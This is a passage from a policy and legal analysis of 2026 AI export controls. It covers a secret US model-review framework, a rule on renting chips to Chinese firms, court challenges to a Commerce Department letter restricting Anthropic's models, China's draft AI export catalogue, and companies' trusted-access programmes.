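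### The unpublished framework

The June order gave departments 60 days to design the voluntary review process. They finished around 1 August, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* confirmed this two days later. On 4 August, the White House held a meeting to explain the framework to selected companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details.

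Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn what the framework contained. The order requires the test of cyber capabilities to be kept secret, but it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. A White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but saw no duty to "broadcast" it to everyone.

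Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the August briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed-weight models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that the framework does not clearly define either term.

The definitions matter because the order's threshold concerned only hacking ability, while "national security risk" could include biological weapons or mass persuasion. Taken literally, "state-of-the-art" would no longer cover a model once rivals overtook it, even though the model would be as dangerous as before.

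During the review, which can last 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with a log of who used it. Protect Democracy, relying on press reports, says the developer's own employees would have restricted access. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. According to Fortune, companies are to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials can then test something close to the finished product, but any serious problem will emerge when a delay is most expensive.

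The framework does not apply to open-weight models and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending it to open models. For now, an American company could escape review by publishing its weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. Fortune found, however, that some smaller developers feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

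Even the companies involved may not have a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September described them as essentially relying on memory after commenting on an earlier draft. It also found that the framework had no procedure for companies to publicly report harm that an advanced model causes before its release. This gap had drawn attention after a breach of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, which Semafor attributed to OpenAI.

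### Attempts to obtain the text

Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit, filed on 1 September, to enforce Freedom of Information Act requests. The group had asked four government bodies for the framework, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework.

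The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed how little they disclosed. The two sides agreed that month on producing records. But in November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to hand over key documents.

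Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A published cyber test could help developers train models to score just under the threshold, and details of a secure testing site could help thieves. These arguments are weaker for the definition of a covered model or the criteria for a trusted partner. A company needs this information to tell whether its model is covered and whether it qualifies as a partner.

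Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. The last question has practical consequences for allies, some of which want assured access. When Axios asked whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner, the White House and the European Union declined to comment, and the United Kingdom did not respond.

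The government has not named the trusted partners or explained how an organisation becomes one, so a bank in Nairobi or Kansas cannot know how to qualify. The executive order also provides no procedure for cases where officials still object to a model on the thirtieth day. Since participation is voluntary, the developer should be free to release the model anyway, but the Commerce Department could then send another letter like the one of 12 June.

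### Renting chips to Chinese companies

The November rule on remote access requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had previously treated such rentals as outside the export regulations, in a 2009 opinion that it reaffirmed in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

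BIS did not reverse that opinion outright. The new licence requirement attaches to the chips, not to the rental itself. Its threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance is low. At about 15,800 units per H100, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This is less than one percent of a typical frontier training cluster of 100,000 processors, so the rule affects far more than the training of the largest models.

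The rule can apply long after a sale. Morrison Foerster explains that a change of use can trigger the licence requirement, even if the chips have changed hands since they were exported. For example, a Kenyan operator could buy 1,000 H100s without a licence and rent them to European firms, but it would need permission to rent 800 of them to a Chinese company later.

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is far longer than the ninety minutes Anthropic reportedly had to adjust. The data centres can also read the rule and, until 19 January, comment on it.

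BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury was also one of the three departments that the June order assigned to design the review framework. Decisions about access to both chips and models have thus moved partly away from BIS, which has traditionally run export controls.

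Data-centre operators also face uncertainty about whether their earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions on this point as "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend contracts it believed were lawful when it signed them.

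## Does US law allow these restrictions, and can anyone challenge them?

The June letter to Anthropic probably went further than US export law allows, but no court has ruled on it, and a challenger would have struggled to get it overturned. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make a good case for controlling the export of a model's weights. It has a weaker case for restricting the Nairobi bank's access, because the bank only sends questions to the developer's servers and reads the answers. Even with a good legal argument, a challenger may fail because Congress has exempted export controls from the law people usually use to sue federal agencies.

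### An unusually broad letter

BIS sends each is-informed letter privately to one company, and the letters usually have a narrow target. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow these letters.

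The commerce secretary's letter to Anthropic imposed a worldwide restriction, not one limited to suspect customers. It gave no reason for the restriction but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. The regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The letter therefore covered both the Nairobi bank and a Kenyan student on a visa in Boston.

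Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon, according to S&P Global. When lawmakers pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The two provisions it cited

The first provision, section 744.22 of the export regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk.

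A ban on every foreigner is much harder to justify. The government would have to argue that any account anywhere might be a front for one of the listed countries. That argument has some basis, since the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used ordinary commercial accounts. But almost any useful product could be diverted in this way, so the argument would turn a rule about particular countries into a rule about the whole world. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide use of this provision unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

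The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, fits the letter's geographic scope better because it isn't limited to listed countries. It allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. One example the statute gives of an interim control is informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress expected letters of this general kind.

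The same section also sets out how the government should identify these technologies. Several agencies take part, the public has a chance to comment, and officials must take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well the controls would limit its spread abroad.

Anthropic's tests bear on the first and third factors. If a Chinese model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, withholding Fable 5 would not have kept that ability from anyone. Officials could answer that they were worried about what else the model might do once someone got past its safeguards. Because the letter gave no reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether officials weighed any of this.

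The provision also applies only to "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for making a missile part clearly qualify, but the letter did not say which items Fable and Mythos were supposedly necessary for. The regulations do list "models" as a form that technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that word to 1996 or earlier, long before today's AI.

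BIS had a more orderly option in 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that officials want to control before they settle on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish the technical characteristics that worry the government. Every developer would then know whether its model was affected.

### Is a reply to a prompt an export?

The letter used existing export rules to define what it restricted. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, it covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, moving it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in America. The first three involve moving the model, which doesn't happen when the Nairobi bank sends a prompt. The fourth, known as a deemed export, requires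 a "release" of technology or source code.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs, and any access to the running model.

The weights fit the rules most easily. Anyone who receives them can run the model, so giving them to a foreign engineer plausibly releases technology. But this theory covers hardly any of the people who lost access under the letter. It would apply mainly to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein notes that these might include the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

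On the second theory, an individual answer can be controlled technology. The export rules cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a reply explaining how to build such software might count as information necessary for its development. The government would not need to argue that the user had received something, because the user plainly receives the reply. But most replies, such as a summary of a loan application, contain no such information. To justify a complete ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones. The factual dispute over Amazon's bypass would then matter legally. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and never mentioned outputs.

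The third theory comes closest to what the letter did, but it has the least support in the existing rules. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology. Briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily enough, and neither is a theoretical chance to get at the technology. Fable's users don't see its weights or source code.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also treated remote use of software through cloud services as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter in June.

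The regulations treat ordinary software in a similar way. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving that colleague the object code is not, even though a skilled engineer may be able to reconstruct some of the source from it. A Fable user gets less than that colleague, because they never hold a copy of the program.

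The government's best reply is that distillation can move a model's capability abroad without moving its weights. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Harvard Law Review argues that the rules already tolerate a comparable risk with object code, though the comparison is inexact because BIS chose to exclude object code and could choose differently for AI. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, whereas the letter barred foreigners from using the model at all.

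The export lawyer Loveless gives a more general version of the government's case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models. This is a good reason for Congress or BIS to control such models, but it doesn't explain why using one over the internet counts as exporting it.

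Some arguments for Anthropic's side are also weak. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have relied on the exclusion for widely disseminated software. It seems doubtful that this exclusion covers a model that hundreds of millions of people could use but none could download or pass on.

It is not clear that the government would have done better with the Treasury's sanctions powers. Sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but they were imposed under a different statute, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" and has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

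The Commerce Department kept its theory when it began to restore access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which still described the approved partners' access in terms of exports and deemed exports.

### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give BIS explicit power over remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies using cloud services to rent advanced chips they could not legally buy.

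The bill would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act covers, alongside exports and transfers. BIS could then require licences for remote access and punish violations. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, officials would first have to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The government would still have to show that a model is an item it can control, so the bill would not settle every dispute about the June letter.

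Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. According to McCormick's office in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the problem is that the existing Act "does not explicitly address remote access". Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, or at least that the House thought so.

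PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* shows that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still pending at the end of June. The November rule on foreign data centres covered part of the problem by controlling the chips rather than their rental, which suggests that BIS was still reluctant to treat remote access as an export in itself.

### What a court can review

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. It lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself. Section 4821(a) of the Export Control Reform Act exempts nearly all export control decisions from this kind of review. The most natural complaints about the June letter are that it offered no reasons or evidence and singled out one company, but because of this exemption a challenger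 cannot bring them in the usual way.

BIS accused the delivery company FedEx of 53 violations for carrying restricted goods to buyers in France and Pakistan, and FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. FedEx then sued, arguing that it handled about 15 million packages a day and could not fairly be held responsible for violations it didn't know about. The government replied that the exemption kept the whole case out of court.

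Judge Bates (2020) disagreed in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. He held that courts could still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency had exceeded its legal authority (*ultra vires* claims). FedEx lost on both. Its constitutional claim was that the rules arbitrarily burdened its business, but for this kind of economic burden the government needed only a rational connection between the rules and a legitimate aim, and national security easily met that test.

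FedEx appealed only on the question of authority. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, wrote that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary legal or factual mistake isn't enough, and courts also defer to the government on national security. Millett repeated an earlier court's description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

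Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, made a similar attempt after BIS restricted exports to it because BIS believed it used forced labour. The company denied this and argued that the statute allowed such listings only for threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation. Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, rejected the argument because the statute also lets the government take "any other action as is necessary" to carry it out, unless another law forbids that action.

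These decisions would be a serious problem for anyone challenging the June letter. The best arguments about access come from BIS's regulations and published advice, and Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. A judge could therefore accept everything BIS had said about cloud services and still uphold the letter. Katsas was also not persuaded by a pending bill that would have expressly authorized what BIS had done. He reasoned that Congress might be settling a disputed question, and that an unenacted bill could not create a clear prohibition. The Remote Access Security Act would probably help a challenger no more than that bill did.

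A challenger would do better to rely on the statute. It defines an export within the United States as a release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person, so a lawyer could argue that Congress left out the mere use of a service. The government might respond by citing its power to take any other necessary action. But the letter cited only two provisions, and Millett acknowledged an earlier ruling that, even in these suits, an agency can defend its action only with the justification it gave at the time. Still, Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework "facially plausible", and that may be enough under such a lenient test.

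Anthropic could have made a constitutional argument about procedure, since it reportedly got ninety minutes' notice and no written reasons. FedEx objected instead to the content of the rules, and neither appeal decided a procedural claim. Arguing that the ban was excessive would be riskier. Under the Act, the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, but Bates suggested that judging what is necessary might be a political question, which courts leave to elected officials.

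### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment might offer a stronger claim, since courts are very suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone can speak. The nearest precedent is the government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which left no clear answer. In 1996 a court in Washington upheld controls on cryptographic software. Three years later, an appeals court in California held that encryption source code was speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing system was unlawful. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the controls before the court could rule again.

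Model weights are harder to describe as speech than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that no person wrote and nobody can read the way they can read a program. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

A model's answers look much more like speech, and people have an interest in receiving them as well as in asking questions. If the government avoids the problem of "release" by treating each answer as the controlled item, it is openly requiring a licence for written information. It might be able to defend a narrow rule about working attack code, but a ban that also stops loan summaries would be much harder to justify.

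### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers brought the case that came closest to testing the letter. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its developers included Canadians working from Canada, so the order applied to part of its staff even though the company was American. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

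Legion sued on 23 June, eleven days after the letter. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it while the case was pending. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority by treating access as a release, and that the model and its answers were protected informational materials. Anthropic, which had the most obvious grounds to sue, was not a party to the suit and was negotiating with the government.

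The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No judge had answered that question. Courts generally will not rule on an order that no longer affects anyone, though they make an exception for short-lived measures likely to affect the same plaintiff again. A government can therefore usually avoid a ruling by withdrawing its letter within a few weeks, even though the customer has lost service in the meantime.

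### Users and governments abroad

The Nairobi bank could file an *ultra vires* claim of its own. Changji Esquel's case shows that American courts will consider such a claim from a foreign company, although they apply the same demanding test. The bank would also have to show that the letter caused it a real injury that a court order could remedy. A lost service would be good evidence, but only while the service was still off.

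In one respect, the bank would be in a worse position than Changji Esquel, which was named on a public list and could petition the Commerce Department for removal. The June letter was a private instruction to Anthropic, and the bank would have had to rely on Anthropic to apply for a licence.

Constitutional arguments would help the bank even less. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a free-speech claim would have to come from someone in the United States, such as the developer or an American customer. If a foreign bank had an American subsidiary that had also lost access, its best option might be to let the subsidiary sue.

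Foreign governments can generally bring civil suits in American courts, but the appeals court in Washington has held that a foreign state is not a "person" with a right to due process. The United Kingdom would have had a concrete injury to sue over in June, because its AI Security Institute lost access to the models while still evaluating them. Governments can also object outside court, as the European Commission did when it warned publicly that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Non-discrimination is a familiar principle of trade law, but the Export Control Reform Act gives American judges little room to apply it.

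## What do China and the AI companies themselves restrict?

China proposed export controls on its own AI technology in October 2026, but under the draft, foreigners could still send questions to Chinese models over the internet, the kind of access that the June letter to Anthropic cut off. Chinese officials mainly want to control the transfer of the technology itself, including model weights and the companies that own them. American developers had been choosing their foreign customers for years before either government intervened. Since April 2026, they have also reserved some of their models with the strongest hacking abilities for selected partners.

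### Announcement No. 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2025) explained after an earlier revision that nobody may export a "prohibited" technology and that exporting a "restricted" one requires a licence. Companies can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract.

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, computing clusters, information processing and agents (AI systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks).

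Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for a Chinese magazine, gives the thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if it met any one of these conditions:

- training the model took at least 10^26 computational operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights);
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first number is the same one the United States used in its Diffusion Rule. On its own, it would probably miss some of China's largest models. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Many recent models are "sparse", meaning they use only a fraction of their weights for any given token. A sparse model with 100 billion active weights would reach the threshold only after this many tokens:

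10^26 ÷ (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 167 trillion

That is more than four times the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported using for its Qwen3 models in 2025. The parameter test counts all weights, including inactive ones, so it would cover a huge sparse model even if that model needed less computation. According to Rong, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

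The ranking test covers smaller models that perform unusually well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the parameter test, but Rong places it in the global top ten. A ranking will keep up with progress better than a fixed parameter threshold, but leaderboards often disagree, so a developer near tenth place may not know whether it needs a licence. Its status could also change when a competitor releases a better model.

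Other entries depend on a model's training data or purpose. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Chinese law uses these terms for the two most sensitive classes of data. The draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI.

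The draft would restrict an agent technology that could, for example, choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 percent accuracy, or break a task into at least 20 steps and complete 90 percent of them. It would prohibit high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. An agent's success rate depends heavily on the tasks in the test, so these thresholds are less precise than they look. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mostly want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

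Still, a Chinese developer can read these thresholds and argue about them. The American test for a "covered frontier model" is classified.

### Which foreign uses would need a licence?

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (央视新闻, 2026), the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to somewhere outside it.

| How a restricted Chinese model reaches a foreign user | Proposed treatment |
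|---|---|
| Through an API, website, app or online software service | Not controlled |
| As a lightweight version running on the user's own device | Not controlled |
| From weights that the developer has already published | Not controlled |
| From weights that the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
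| Installed locally abroad in other ways | Ordinary licence |

The Nairobi bank could therefore keep using Kimi K3 through Moonshot's API, or download the weights that Moonshot has already released. But if it wanted Baidu to install ERNIE 5.0 on the bank's servers so that loan applications never left Kenya, Baidu would need a licence, because it has not published that model's weights. The draft is strictest about the arrangement that a bank worried about privacy, or about losing its connection, might prefer.

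An automatic licence is a light requirement. The spokesperson said companies would in effect be able to export as soon as they filed. But the Chinese draft would still require developers to notify the government before publishing a restricted model, whereas the Diffusion Rule would have let American developers publish weights without filing anything. Chinese officials could also make approval less automatic later without designing a new system.

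The spokesperson said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country. Yuyuan Tantian contrasts this with American policy, which it accuses of sorting the world by country and political camp. The contrast is partly fair, because the published thresholds are based on technology, not destination. But the ministry also promises easier terms for some exports between members of China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so a buyer's nationality would matter a little.

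### The registration duty already in force

The public could comment on the draft from 16 October to 15 November. The final catalogue does not appear to have been issued as of early December 2026, so the thresholds are still proposals.

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it exports any of the listed technologies, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. It must name the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

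The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It also applies when the technology's owner or actual controller becomes a foreign entity. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

The ownership clause fits the case of Manus, an AI agent start-up that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. Rong says the case helped push China towards these controls. The ministry doesn't mention Manus, but a duty to register would alert officials to a similar sale before it closed.

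So far, registration does not seem to have stopped the best-known developers. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked outlet, reported a week after the announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad. But the outlet has an interest in making the process look easy, and the experience of two prominent companies is weak evidence of how a small one would fare.

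### An offer of open models, and talk of limits

The draft came three months after China promised to share more of its AI. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping offered to promote Chinese open models and to train thousands of AI practitioners from developing countries. At the time, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's best models (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*).

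Reports of those talks differ on what officials were considering. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story of 7 July, describes possible licensing for both closed-weight and open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks also covered models not yet released. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, however, officials were considering limits on foreign downloads of weights but would still let overseas customers use the models as a service.

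Officials had decided nothing at that stage. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* lists options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and notes that the only concrete proposal came from an unofficial roundtable of legal scholars. The October draft is closest to OODA Loop's account but milder, because it keeps online services open and lets companies publish weights if they file first.

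China has practical reasons to keep its models open. Its developers cannot buy as many advanced chips as their American rivals. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that they compensate by publishing their models and letting programmers around the world improve them. Tan also sees a commercial motive, since countries that adopt Chinese models may then buy Chinese chips and cloud services.

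In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares this with Huawei's expansion in telecoms and warns that free weights can make users dependent on the Chinese products sold alongside them. A bank that has downloaded the weights depends on China less than an API customer does, but it would still need China for the next version, and perhaps for the hardware.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, ten days after Xi's speech and soon after the reported talks. If the draft becomes final unchanged, the controls would be mostly compatible with Xi's offer. Developing countries would get general-purpose models, while China would hold back specialised hacking tools and models trained on sensitive state data.

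General-purpose models are hard to separate from hacking tools. RANE describes GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. If the next such model counted as restricted flaw-finding technology, Chinese officials would have to choose between promoting it abroad and controlling it.

### Which countries and owners do companies refuse?

American AI companies had their own export policies well before June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the countries they serve. Both lists include Kenya but not China. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, though its terms had already excluded the country. The lists give no reasons for including or excluding each country, so a government whose country is missing has no stated standard to meet.

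In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it does not support, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments and could use subsidiaries to copy its models through distillation. If a Chinese company bought 51 percent of the Nairobi bank, the bank could lose its account even though Anthropic supports Kenya and the bank's work had not changed.

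This rule resembles the headquarters test in US chip licensing. A numerical threshold is predictable, and a company's ownership is easier to check than the nationality of everyone who uses its account. But ownership is a poor guide to behaviour. The rule excludes a Chinese-owned hotel chain in Nairobi but not a hacker with a respectable-looking local company. The hotel chain could qualify only by changing its owners.

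### Project Glasswing and trusted access

The newest company restrictions are based on what a model can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to members of Project Glasswing so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The named partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. That describes the kind of organisation Anthropic wanted, but an outsider couldn't apply and qualify by fitting the description.

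*Cut Off*, a commentary Leicht wrote that spring, describes security start-ups and allied governments scrolling through the announcement and finding only "a limited selection of U.S.-based corporations". A bank in Nairobi might still have benefited indirectly, because it runs software from Microsoft and others that the partners were repairing. But the bank could not use Mythos to check its own systems.

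OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and is easier to join. Individual security workers can verify their identity to get fewer refusals on legitimate work, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. In April, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI restricted its most capable tools more tightly. Leicht notes that the company limited the release of GPT-5.5-cyber, a model reportedly similar to Mythos, through an initiative called Daybreak.

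| Company rule | Basis for admission | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of supported countries | The customer's location | Most countries, including Kenya but not China |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | No majority owner based in an unsupported country | Most companies in supported countries |
| Project Glasswing | Selection by Anthropic, later with US officials involved | Mostly large American organisations |
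| Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified identity and defensive work | Individuals and teams who apply |

The Glasswing list did not grow steadily during 2026. The June letter interrupted access to Mythos 5, and in mid-July Tan still described Mythos as available only to selected American organisations. Most foreign customers gained wider access through Fable 5, the more guarded version of the model, rather than by joining the programme.

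If either company closes a user's account, the user can ask that same company to reconsider. This is of little use to an organisation that was never invited to join Glasswing. Without published criteria, such an organisation could not show that the company had made a mistake.

Companies also have reasons besides safety to limit access. Leicht argues that each extra user of a frontier model takes up scarce computing power, unlike an extra buyer of ordinary software, so developers have less reason to court new customers abroad. Cheaper computing helps only partly, because it lowers the price of last year's abilities while the newest ones stay expensive. Customers who are turned away may find it hard to tell whether the company considers them a security risk or has too few chips.

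Leicht expected these pressures to make unlimited API access the exception. New models would go first to security agencies, then to trusted firms, and only later to everyone else. The limited release of GPT-5.6 roughly followed this pattern, but only for 12 days. So far, the prediction has been more accurate for specialised hacking models than for the general models most businesses use.

### To whom do they answer?

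China's commerce ministry answers to the State Council, the country's cabinet, and through it to the Communist Party leadership. Chinese developers have some influence over the ministry's decisions. Yuyuan Tantian's lawyers said that officials had changed technical details of the draft over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. China's regulations on technology trade also let a company that is refused a licence ask for an administrative review or sue. Formally, this is more than most exporters get under the American statute, though a Chinese court seems unlikely to overrule the ministry on national security.

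Foreign customers have much less say. Anyone could email a comment on the draft, but the announcement contains no promise to publish or answer comments. Foreign customers would probably have the most influence through their own governments, which China hopes to win over by offering open models.

American companies answer first to their boards and investors. The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have unusual structures meant to protect a public mission. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic chooses some of its directors, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. Neither arrangement gives rejected customers a right to a hearing. Paying customers have contracts, but these generally leave the company wide freedom to suspend service.

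The companies also have to obey the US government, as the June letter showed. Anthropic's foreign customers had no part in its talks with American officials about restoring their service.

Competition gives refused customers some of the protection that an appeal would. A bank that one developer refuses can go to another, including a Chinese one. A company that turns away good customers loses money, while a government that refuses a licence bears little of that loss directly. This protection is weakest for the most sensitive abilities, because developers tend to restrict them at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, limited their strongest hacking models to chosen users within weeks of each other that spring.

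## Do access restrictions improve security?

Keeping the best hacking models away from most people probably improves security, but only for some months after each release. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, no downloadable model matched it at breaking into computer networks, but by November one did. The effect of a restriction during those months depends largely on who keeps access, because defenders find and fix flaws with the same models that attackers would use to exploit them.

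### What restrictions are supposed to prevent

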